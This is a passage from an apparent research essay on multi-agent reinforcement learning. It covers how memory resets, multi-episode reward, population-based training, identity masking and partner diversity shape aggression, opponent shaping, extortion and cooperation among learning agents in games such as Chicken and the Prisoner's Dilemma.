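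Clearing the agent's own memory has much less effect. An agent that always plays hawk doesn't need to remember doing so, because its reputation lies in what others remember or have learned. Its own memory matters when it has to adapt its toughness to the partner, for example by testing whether that partner backs down.

Designers increasingly want memory to persist, since an agent that starts from nothing each episode repeats its mistakes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as especially useful when memory spans several episodes, because rewards collected across them can show which memories are worth keeping. This deliberately connects what happens in one episode to reward in another, which removes one of the two protections a reset was supposed to provide, although the connection by itself has nothing to do with toughness.

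### Reward summed over several episodes

The other protection depends on which rewards count toward an action. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains a language-model agent that takes notes in some sessions and answers questions in others. A note-taking session earns reward for using its tools correctly, plus the average score of all the question sessions in the same run. This makes sense for notes, which are only useful if they help later. But if a designer applied the same rule to agents that met a different partner in each session, a fight in an early session would get credit for the easier sessions that followed, even if the designer called each session an episode.

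Research on opponent shaping does this on purpose, by training an agent to influence how its partner learns. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own weights θ₁ to increase its reward R₁(θ₁, θ₂). Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead increases R₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to its own weights θ₂. A LOLA agent therefore favors actions that push the partner's next update in a direction that increases the agent's own reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat. But the method requires knowledge of how the partner learns, and it accounts for only about one learning step ahead.

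*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats each episode as a single move in a larger game. The partner updates its weights after every episode, and M-FOS learns to maximize its own total reward over 100 episodes. A low score in an early episode is worthwhile if it teaches the partner to give way in later ones.

The methods were tested in a harsh version of Chicken. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 1 point and the dove loses 1. When two hawks meet, each loses 100.

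| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner against naive learner | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LOLA against naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS against naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Both shaping methods won nearly all of the payoff against naive learners. After a single update, LOLA usually played hawk with high probability, and partners that learned from the resulting losses switched to dove. When two LOLA agents played each other, both took this approach, and their score implies that they escalated about 86% of the time. Two M-FOS agents avoided that outcome, helped by a training schedule that started them against naive learners and only gradually switched them to playing each other.

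The outcome of matches between LOLA and M-FOS depended on which agent committed first. When M-FOS had to start from a random strategy, LOLA won by 0.87 to −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Acting tough early helps an agent when its partner is still learning, and an agent whose horizon spans many episodes has reason to do it.

Language models can also learn to shape how a partner learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of 2-billion-parameter models in trials of five 20-round episodes. One model, the shaper, updated its weights only after the whole trial, to increase its total reward. Its partner updated after every episode, to increase that episode's reward. In the Chicken game, a hawk facing a dove got 3 and the dove got 1, two doves got 2 each, and two hawks got −5 each.

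Without a shaper, every run settled on one model playing hawk and the other dove. Which model played hawk varied, so both averaged 2.00 over ten runs. With a shaper, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its partner 1.01. The shaper stopped yielding early in training, and its partner learned to yield. The two scores add up to about 4 in both cases, so hardly any fights remained after training, and counting fights would again not have shown the difference.

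The same method also improved cooperation in some games. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each can play safe alone. Two naive learners mostly played safe and had an average reward of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. Summing reward over several episodes gives an agent a reason to influence its partner's learning, and the game's payoffs determine whether that influence helps or exploits the partner.

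### What happens when researchers wipe the shaper's memory

Researchers can also test resets directly in shaping experiments by clearing the shaper's memory between episodes and seeing whether it still influences its partner. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* with Shaper, a recurrent network that normally keeps its internal state through all the episodes of a trial. They used matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. A player who always does the same thing loses this game, so a shaper has to keep track of what its partner has learned.

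| Average reward against a naive learner | Memory kept between episodes | Memory wiped between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of 2 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Episodes of 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Wiping the network's memory between episodes stopped it from shaping its partner when episodes were very short. When episodes lasted 100 steps, the network could work out the partner's current strategy from scratch in each one, and the wipe made no difference. In both cases the reward covered the whole trial, so the network still had an incentive to shape its partner even when it had lost the ability.

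An agent needs even less memory in games where a constant stance is effective. Khan and colleagues also ran an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, which remembers at most the previous step but likewise learns from the reward of a whole trial. It gained no advantage in matching pennies, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged −1.0 and its partner −1.3, while two naive learners got −2.0 each. Chicken probably resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma here, since an agent can teach partners to yield just by playing hawk every time. Wiping the agent's memory therefore does little to stop it from learning to be tough if its reward still spans several episodes.

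In a different test, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of all moves, cleared after each episode. In Chicken, the learner with the count scored 2.60 points and the other scored 1.38, but the letters that stood for the moves had already inclined both models toward that outcome. When the partner's moves had other letters, the result reversed, with 1.00 for the learner with the count and 3.00 for the other. A shaper facing a partner with those same letters still got nearly the maximum.

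Extra memory within an episode thus did not produce shaping. But this test doesn't establish which part of the shaper's advantage mattered, because the comparison model, unlike the shaper, had its memory cleared after each episode and also learned only from that episode's reward. Together with the Good Shepherd results, this suggests that a designer worried about toughness should first check the span over which the algorithm sums reward.

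### Selection between episodes

An outer loop that chooses which learners survive can also reward agents for sacrificing performance in one episode to do better in a later one. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with the designer then keeping the agent that did best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing earlier ones, selection would favor doing so even if each game was a separate episode.

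PBT is an outer loop of this kind. Krueger and colleagues used a version that, every *T* training steps, replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies from the top 20% and then randomly varied settings such as the learning rate. They scored each learner on the last step of each interval and tested the method on two small problems.

The first was a prediction task. A learner had to guess two random numbers centered on zero, so the best guess for both was zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step, so a learner could accept a larger error now to make its next prediction easier. Learners did not pick up this strategy under ordinary training, but they often did under PBT.

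In the second, the agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma against its past self. When it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in either row, so a learner with γ = 0 should end up earning −0.5 at every step, although steady cooperation would earn 0. PBT led to cooperation most often when intervals were short and populations were large. Short intervals make selection more frequent. Large populations (up to 1,000 learners) are more likely to contain a few learners that cooperate unusually often, which are then copied through selection.

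PBT had this effect even with an interval of one step, when it could not have been adding up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent's current behavior is correlated with its recent behavior. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table when PBT scores it. A learner that defects does well for one step, but then gets lower rewards because of its earlier defection.

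They checked the two explanations separately. First they replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase total reward over the last *T* steps. This produced cooperation only when *T* was greater than 1, as expected if a longer time horizon leads to cooperation. Then they dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. If an agent usually repeats itself, the average for cooperating comes mostly from cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, and the average for defecting comes mostly from defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. These runs needed a favorable start, in which they gave the agent one bad memory of defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

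The Q-learning result suggests that blocking credit may not be enough, because the agent sometimes acted as though the future mattered even though no reward from a later step counted toward an earlier action and nothing selected among learners. For toughness, the equivalent would be an agent that usually fights, usually faces partners it has already frightened, and so has a misleadingly high average reward for fighting. Clearing the partners' memory between episodes would prevent this, because the agent's past actions could no longer affect its present circumstances.

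The researchers designed both problems to be easy, so that a learner would pick up any incentive its training exposed. In the second, the learner's whole strategy was a single number. The tests therefore show that selection can overcome a short horizon, but not how often it does in larger systems. Carlsmith expects that in some setups, outer loops exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates inside them.

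Krueger and colleagues also ran a somewhat richer simulation, in which a system recommended articles to ten types of users. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. The system's only task was to predict clicks, but it could make that easier by changing who its users were and what they liked. With 20 learners and an interval of 10, PBT improved accuracy sooner and changed the user base and users' interests faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so weak learners may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

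### Rotating learners and rotating partners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more copies than steps between PBT scorings, no learner returns to the same copy before it is next scored. A learner that cooperates then improves the next step for its replacement, which raises the replacement's score, so selection no longer favors the learner that cooperated.

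In the two small problems, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of training without PBT. It also prevented cooperation from taking over in the Q-learning runs, except in a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because frequent copying makes a small population nearly uniform, so the learner that receives the benefit is often a copy of the one that provided it.

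In the recommendation simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far users changed when PBT was running. Without PBT, it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies developing different mixes of users. The best recommendations then differ between copies, so a learner that keeps moving between them can't adapt to any one.

A designer could instead have PBT score learners only in newly reset environments, with partners that have never met them or trained with them, so that a learner's past could not improve its score. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and each round of scoring would require extra computation.

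Rotating an agent's partners works on the same principle as context swapping. An agent that fights at a loss moves on before the frightened partner can yield to it, so another agent gets the easier contest. But context swapping takes the learner away from everything it has affected, whereas a new partner may still know about the fight. If a public record follows the agent under a fixed name, *q* stays at 1 no matter how often its partners change.

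The copies in context swapping are also separate from one another, while agents in a partner pool share the same partners, so an agent may meet a partner it has already fought. Partners that keep learning connect the agents further, because they carry what they learn from one agent into their contests with the others. If many agents in the pool fight, partners may learn to yield to strangers, and an agent can then benefit from a reputation that others built.

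## Hiding identities and randomizing the partner pool

Designers can make agents strangers to each other by drawing partners at random or by hiding partners' identities. Random drawing lowers the chance that an agent meets the same partner again, while masking stops it from recognizing that partner if they do meet. Masking has no effect in a pool of two agents, since each knows who the other must be. With a public scoreboard, an agent can have a reputation with everyone in a pool of a thousand even if it never meets the same partner twice.

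### Pecking orders from one-round contests

The experiment by Rachum and colleagues isolates recognition well, because the agents could see only their opponent's number. Each of the six agents had its own neural network and trained only with the other five. In every episode, they split into three random pairs, and each pair played one round of Chicken. The networks updated after every 512 episodes, and each pair met about 100 times between updates.

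For each pair, the researchers compared how often each agent played hawk against the other. If the rates differed by more than 55 percentage points, they counted the more aggressive agent as dominant. The 300 groups formed 248 different hierarchies, most of which appeared in only one group and none in more than three. Which agents became dominant looks close to arbitrary, since 300 random draws from the 720 possible rankings of six agents would give about 245 different rankings.

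The shape of the hierarchies was much less random. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each of the 15 pairs had settled its roles independently, only about 2% of hierarchies would have had no cycles. An agent's play against one opponent must therefore be connected to its play against the others. One likely reason is that each agent uses a single network against all five opponents, so a win against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the rest. Another is that some networks start out more likely to play hawk.

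Lasting dominance relations formed even though *H* was zero throughout, because the networks kept learning whom to fear.

These relations can also survive when agents are replaced. In the transplant test, Rachum and colleagues took up to four agents from a trained group, put them among untrained newcomers, and trained the newcomers. They scored only pairs of newcomers, which had no history with each other. The median match of 80% mentioned earlier came from groups with two transplanted agents and four newcomers, compared with 50% expected by chance.

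The newcomers had taken over the numbers of the agents that left. Veterans kept playing hawk against the numbers they used to dominate and dove against those that used to dominate them. Veterans therefore played hawk less often against a newcomer with a formerly high-ranking number, so it learned that hawk earned more and probably kept playing hawk against other newcomers.

So a designer can replace two thirds of the agents in a pool and leave most of its pecking order intact. Reassigning the agents' identifying numbers at the same time would separate the old order from the agents who held those ranks, but the veterans would treat new agents according to another agent's record until they relearned. Reassigning the numbers at random in every episode has the same effect as hiding them, because a number then carries no information.

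### What masking does to the number of fights

Rachum and colleagues also made recognition less reliable by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in 0% to 100% of episodes, in steps of 10%, and trained ten groups at each level. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more the two agents in a pair differed in how often they played hawk, which ties dominance relations to recognition. The researchers measured this difference and not how often both agents played hawk, so the result does not show what happened to fighting.

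The payoffs suggest that fighting would increase. As calculated earlier, agents that can't tell each other apart and all play alike fight in about 15% of meetings and have an average payoff of −0.77, while agents in a settled hierarchy never fight and average 1.5. Payoffs in the hierarchy vary widely by rank, but nearly all agents do better with it.

| Opponents the agent dominates, out of five | Average payoff in a hierarchy | Average payoff when masked |
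|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 3.6 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 2.2 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.77 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.77 |
| 0 | −2.0 | −0.77 |

Only the lowest-ranked agent benefits when identities are hidden. Hiding identities can remove a reward for toughness and still increase escalation, because the agents also lose their way of settling who yields.

The 15% figure assumes that all the agents behave the same way, as copies of one network would. Separately trained networks can specialize instead. With these payoffs, it is also stable for two of the six agents to always play hawk and the other four to always play dove, even if no agent recognizes another. The two hawks meet in one of the 15 possible pairings, so about 7% of meetings escalate and the average payoff is 0.13, which is better than the symmetric outcome but worse than the hierarchy.

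Hiding identities imperfectly may be worse than hiding them completely or not at all. Suppose two agents have settled into dominant and subordinate roles, with each equally likely to hold either one. Each sometimes mistakes its opponent for another agent and so misjudges its own role. They fight when the dominant agent judges its role correctly and the subordinate agent wrongly thinks it is dominant.

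| How often each agent misreads its role | Meetings in which both play hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 16% | −0.58 |
| 25% | 19% | −0.94 |
| Roles abandoned, full mask | 15% | −0.77 |

As long as agents mistake their role no more than about 26% of the time, they still do best by acting on the role they think they have, so they keep doing so. But once the error rate passes about 18%, they fight more than they would under a full mask. A middle-ranked agent would have an error rate of roughly 25% if noise replaced half of the identity numbers. These thresholds are calculated from the payoffs, and trained networks might respond differently, but they are a reason to count fights at intermediate levels of masking before choosing one.

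In the onlooker model described earlier, recognition has the opposite effect, and visibility increases fighting. Baker and colleagues add that when onlookers make more mistakes about who won, aggression moves back toward its level without onlookers, at least in the version of their model where each inherited type can produce hawks, doves and onlookers. Hiding identities should therefore reduce fighting in that version.

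One reason for the difference is that only the onlooker model has an audience to impress. The other is that pairs in the trained groups met thousands of times and could settle into roles, while no two animals in the onlooker model meet twice. Masking will therefore probably raise escalation when pairs meet often enough to settle who yields and the results stay private, and probably lower it when pairs rarely meet and third parties learn the results. Many training environments have both repeated meetings and an audience, and for those the theory makes no clear prediction.

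It may be possible to show agents who their partner is while hiding the partner's contests with others. Pairs could then keep their roles, and agents would have no reason to fight to impress onlookers. Agents could still fight to intimidate a partner they will meet again, so this option suits large pools, where the same pair meets less often, better than small ones.

Another option is to mask identities and give each pair a shared random signal that assigns the prize to one of them. If both follow it, nobody fights and the average is again 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring it, since the agent assigned the prize expects its partner to play dove, and the other expects its partner to play hawk. The roles change from meeting to meeting, so no agent gets −2 every time. The agents would still have to learn to use the signal.

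Turnover also matters because hierarchies have to form before they can reduce conflict. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) notes that animal hierarchies are often stable for long periods, but that forming them among strangers can involve aggressive contests. *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict* (Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with people of differing ability, in which conflict revealed who was able and so reduced later conflict. A pool that keeps bringing in unknown agents may keep repeating the violent early phase. The transplant test suggests an exception when newcomers inherit old numbers, because they can also inherit the established hierarchy.

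### Pool size and who remembers

As the break-even examples showed, random pairing dilutes the reward for toughness if only the opponent remembers a fight, since *q* is then 1/(*N* − 1) in a pool of *N* agents. A public record prevents this by keeping *q* at 1.

Having witnesses is an intermediate case. If one other agent watches each contest, two agents know about a fight instead of one, so *q* doubles. With the Princeton payoffs and *D* = 0.3, a fight needs the following number of later encounters for its gains to make up for its losses:

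| Agents in the pool | Only the opponent remembers | Opponent and one witness | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 41 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 212 | 106 | 2.1 |

These figures are for a single fight. An agent that fights every time builds its reputation one partner at a time, and in a pool of 20 it will have fought half of the others after about 13 encounters. For such an agent, a bigger pool mostly delays the benefit rather than removing it. Random drawing with private memory is therefore most useful when episodes have few encounters relative to the pool size and partners' memories are erased at the reset.

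Dilution weakens cooperation in the same way, because an agent that cheats a partner is less likely to meet that partner again. Leung, Turrini and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, studied this with learning agents that chose whom to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, where each agent remembered only each partner's last action toward it, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both agents in a pairing, not just the one that chose, learned from it whom to pick.

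The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. In groups of 30, over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the rate fell to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%. With observers, agents also chose an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when they had only their own experience, apparently because in that case they stuck to partners they already knew.

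Agents in this experiment could seek out cooperators, which agents in a random pool can't do, so the cooperation rates are probably higher than random pairing would give. The size comparison covers only groups with observers, so it doesn't measure how quickly private memory loses its effect as a pool grows. Still, a single witness per game had a large effect on cooperation. Because a witness also doubles *q* for an agent that fights, a designer who adds witnesses to protect cooperation should also recalculate the reward for toughness.

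### Punishment that spreads through an anonymous pool

When identities are hidden, agents cannot find the one that misbehaved, but in a small pool they can punish everyone instead. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though its members change partners and know only what has happened to them personally.

Under the rule that makes this work, called the contagious strategy, an agent cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on it defects against everybody. After one defection, the victim defects against its next partner, that partner does the same, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until the defections reach the agent that started them.

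In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) calculated the payoff from defecting in a pool of 12 agents with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that starts a wave of defection and keeps defecting meets a cooperator about 30% of the time, with later meetings discounted. Under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, it gets 2 points in those meetings and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.59 per round. It would earn 1 per round by continuing to cooperate, so it loses by starting the wave. For the wave to spread, agents that have met a defector must also prefer defecting to cooperating, which they do if defecting gains them enough in the current round.

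In a larger pool, defection takes longer to spread back to the original defector. Assuming the same doubling, the defector would average roughly 0.95 points in a pool of 100 and 1.06 in a pool of 200. Somewhere between those sizes, contagion stops deterring defection unless the agents are more patient. Kandori had already shown that this kind of cooperation gets harder to sustain as the pool grows and becomes impossible in the limit.

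*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) found that a single accident need not ruin cooperation. With a suitable version of the strategy, cooperation survives small amounts of noise and stays nearly efficient. But *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points out that this requires errors to be rare enough, given the size of the pool, that most rounds have none. If the pool is so large that someone makes an error in almost every round, cooperation among anonymous players collapses.

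Learning agents sometimes act at random because they have to try different actions to learn. Leung and colleagues' agents picked a random action 1% of the time. At that rate, a pool of 200 cooperators would produce about one accidental defection per round. Contagion would then be unlikely to sustain cooperation during training, even if it could do so among fully trained agents.

The evidence from people is not encouraging either. Duffy and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which a cooperative norm failed to emerge among anonymous, randomly matched pairs, but did emerge in fixed pairs as people gained experience. In Duffy and Xie's own experiment, 12 people played in random groups of either two or six, and the groups of six cooperated more. This fits the theory, because a defection in a group of six affects five people at once, so the defections that follow reach the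 original defector sooner. Deb and Gonzalez-Diaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, extended the theory of anonymous enforcement to many other games by adding an opening phase in which one side refrains from cheating and the other refrains from punishing. This does not make such enforcement any easier to learn.

Contagion also requires each agent to remember a bad experience with one partner when it meets the next. If a designer clears memory whenever partners change, the effects of that experience can spread only slowly, through changes to the partners' weights. Clearing memory between partners may therefore destroy cooperation that hiding identities alone would have preserved.

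Toughness does not spread in this way. A frightened agent yields, which gives its next partner no reason to be afraid. However, an agent that was hurt by a stranger may start yielding to all strangers, including the one that hurt it. In a masked pool of *N* agents, the fighter has the same 1/(*N* − 1) chance of meeting its victim again as it would without a mask. A mask therefore reduces *q* to zero only if partners do not change how they treat strangers. In a pool of four or five agents, they might well change, so a designer should combine the mask with a larger pool.

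### New names and distrust of newcomers

Agents can also have names that they are able to replace, a case between permanent names and full anonymity. Friedman and Resnick analyzed it with the internet in mind, where a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. In their model, players meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as above. Newcomers replace a fixed share of players each round, and everyone can see the full history of every name.

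If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round by defecting against them for one round, and everyone then cooperates except by accident. If new names are free, a player can defect, change its name, and return looking like a newcomer. The community can prevent this only by treating newcomers badly. Veterans defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway before others treat them well.

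Suppose 10% of players leave each round. A player that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point. If it then returns under a new name, it loses 2 points whenever a veteran exploits it and misses the chance to exploit a newcomer itself. Veterans have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make renaming unprofitable. This lowers the average payoff from 1 point to about 0.95 per round, so each player loses roughly half a point over an average stay of ten rounds.

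That is a small loss, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in large populations where players occasionally make mistakes. A more generous rule, under which players distrust newcomers only after somebody has misbehaved, barely reduces the loss because somebody in a large population has nearly always misbehaved.

The same logic applies to reputations for toughness. If agents in a training environment can open new accounts or start fresh copies of themselves, the ones that yielded have a reason to drop their names and the ones that fought have a reason to keep theirs. The relevant *D* is then the difference between how partners treat a known fighter and how they treat a name with no record. At first, this may be smaller than the difference between how they treat a fighter and a known yielder. But partners can learn that names with no record often belong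 to agents that backed down. They would then challenge newcomers more often, which would restore much of the reward for a tough record.

A designer can remove partners' reason to treat newcomers worse by renaming all agents at the same moment, but not by making renaming voluntary. When everyone is renamed, good and bad agents both lose their names, so partners can't infer anything about an agent's past from a name with no history.

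Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies for the distrust of newcomers. An entry fee discourages renaming, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. They preferred a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each player one unchangeable name per arena, unconnected to its names elsewhere, so that players are accountable inside the arena and anonymous outside it. The training equivalent would be a name that lasts for one episode or one type of task. Agents could still use names to sustain cooperation within each arena, but neither that cooperation nor a reputation for toughness would carry over to other arenas. The reward for toughness inside an arena is unchanged, so the arena's length and size still have to pass the break-even test.

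### Agents that may leave their partners

Anonymous agents can also protect themselves by leaving a partner. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, trained groups of 20 Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one agent defected, it got 5 and its partner got 0. Each episode lasted 20 rounds. After each round, either partner could leave, and the environment randomly matched agents without partners. Agents knew nothing about a new partner, but from their second round together they could respond to the partner's last move.

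When the environment drew new partners at random every round, the agents quickly learned to defect. When they could choose to stay with a partner or leave, mutual cooperation rose to about 75% of outcomes, although this took around five million episodes. Even after this training, most agents defected in the first round with a new partner, stayed with it anyway, and then switched to cooperating. In later rounds, many left partners that defected.

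The payoffs explain why the hostile first round helps. If everyone cooperated at first sight, an agent could defect, leave, and collect 5 points from a new victim every round. Once strangers defect against each other, a defector has to accept 1 point before it can earn 5, which averages 3 and is no better than a lasting cooperative partnership. It will usually do worse, because agents in stable partnerships aren't available and those it meets are likely to have just left failed ones. Late in one run the researchers followed closely, the cooperators had paired up and the defectors could only exploit one another.

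The outcome was worse when agents could learn separate responses for the first, second and later rounds. Most defected in the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes.

These groups had 20 agents, the same as the pool in the break-even examples. The agents had neither names nor records, so their cooperation came entirely from what happened within partnerships. A designer who masks identities can therefore keep much of that cooperation by letting agents stay with partners they like instead of drawing new ones every round. Longer partnerships also give an agent more encounters in which to profit from having frightened its partner. The partner's freedom to leave limits this, but the balance found in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to Chicken.

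First-round defection in this setting can't be an attempt to build a reputation, because no later partner learns of it. It is easy to misread that way because it looks like toughness toward strangers.

### How masks leak

An agent may still be able to identify its partners after the name field is deleted from its observations. Friedman and Resnick describe a leak in their own scheme, in which an intermediary signs each player's new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. If a new name appears in the game just after someone requests one, the intermediary can guess whose it is. Players can prevent this by waiting a random time before using the name.

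Training environments contain many similar clues. The ones below are inferred from how such environments usually work, and which ones matter will vary.

| Clue | How it identifies a partner | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Agents mention them in messages, or they survive in file names and logs | Replace names everywhere with new random ones |
| Position | The same agent always fills the same slot or starting place | Shuffle slots in every encounter |
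| Timing | One agent replies faster, or appears right after another leaves | Release all actions together |
| Style | Wording, message length or formatting is distinctive | Limit messages to a fixed set, or paraphrase them |
| Statistics | Scores, resources or contest counts carry over between encounters | Reset them, hide them or show coarse ranges |
| Play | An agent has a characteristic opening or response | Shorten encounters or vary the partners' openings |

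A few traits can be enough to identify an agent in a small pool. Five independent yes-or-no traits give 32 combinations, more than enough to tell 20 agents apart. A reputation for toughness requires even less information, because partners only need to know whether an agent fights, not which agent it is. They may be able to infer this from a single visible trait, such as a high score.

Recognizable play is the hardest clue to remove, because agents have to see each other's moves to play. The agents of Weis and colleagues worked out their partners' strategies without any labels. A one-round encounter is too short for this, but in a longer one an agent can show that it is tough in the first few rounds and benefit in the remaining ones, even if its past is hidden.

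Before relying on a mask, a designer can test it by training separate classifiers on exactly what the agents observe. One classifier predicts which partner the agent is facing. If the mask works, it should do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 19 in a pool of 20. A second predicts whether the partner fought in its previous encounter, and it should be no more accurate than always giving the more common answer. The classifiers need the same history that the agents can remember, because a clue that is uninformative in one round may identify a partner over ten. Repeating the test late in training is also useful, since agents may have developed distinctive habits by then.

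## Training with diverse and unfamiliar partners

Hiding identities and drawing partners at random limit what partners know about an agent's past. A varied partner pool instead changes *D*, how much an agent's behavior affects the way partners treat it. An agent that has met only one strategy has little reason to watch its partner, but it has to watch and adjust if its next partner might give in, bully it or deal fairly. The partner can then gain by influencing what the agent sees.

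Where this gain arises depends on the resets. If agents have no names and lose their memories between episodes, what an agent does to one partner can't affect how the next one treats it, unless the partners' weights retain what was learned from it. But within a long episode, the partner sees everything the agent does to it, so *q* is 1 and *H* can be large. Partner diversity then shifts reputation-building into the episode and may make it more rewarding there.

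### How a varied pool led to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents under these conditions in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma without partner labels described earlier. In half their episodes, the learners played against fixed strategies. Each strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The payoffs imply that, over a long episode, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of these strategies.

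The researchers tried two learning algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict how a game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favors actions with higher predicted reward. The agents learned to cooperate with each other with either algorithm.

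Two changes to the setup each led to mutual defection instead. In the first, agents received a label at the start of the episode that gave a fixed partner's five probabilities or marked the partner as a learner. In the second, learners trained only against another learner. For PPI, the second change also meant pretraining on random moves instead of games between random fixed strategies, so the PPI result doesn't separate the effect of the partners from that of the pretraining.

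Labels probably prevented cooperation because an agent that knows it is facing a learner doesn't have to infer this from its partner's moves. It can learn one response for learners and another for fixed strategies, and the learners then affect each other much as they would without the varied pool. But these labels revealed a fixed partner's whole strategy, far more than a name reveals, so the result doesn't show that lasting names would prevent cooperation.

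To find out how diversity led to cooperation, the researchers trained the stages separately. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it learned the most rewarding response within the episode.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. The new agent's reward reached about 1.25 with A2C but about 0.9 with PPI. They suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or A2C may have found a better way to exploit its partner. A2C's play was also less regular, which they take as a sign of a complex adversarial strategy.

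Finally, two extorting agents trained against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation within the episode, and the weight updates then reinforced the change. PPI agents ended up cooperating. A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

In the full mixed pool, these stages happen together. The fixed strategies keep agents adaptable, which lets other learners pressure them. Partway through training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more as it went on. When a partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that did not behave like tit-for-tat, the learners mostly defected.

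### Extortion in numbers

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gets 2. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates gives up 1 point per round and gets back 1.6 on average, a net gain of 0.6. The agent gets 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, a net gain of 1.2. If the partner always defects, both soon get nothing. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the agent gains twice as much. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012.

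| How often the agent returns cooperation | Agent's average if the partner always cooperates | Partner's average if it always cooperates | Better choice for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | Cooperate |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Cooperate |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.2 | Cooperate |
| 40% | 1.6 | −0.2 | Defect |

When the agent returns cooperation only half the time, its partner gains nothing from cooperating and the agent averages 1.5 points. The agent can't average more than this with a partner that would rather defect than lose points. The A2C agent's score of 1.25 is halfway between this limit and the 1 point that each side gets from mutual cooperation.

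If two agents each return 80% of the other's cooperation, cooperation shrinks by a fifth every round and both agents' average payoffs fall toward zero. Either agent could raise its average to 0.6 by cooperating every time, so training pushes both toward cooperation. The trained networks used more complicated strategies, but this simple case shows how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation.

### Why this result is also a warning

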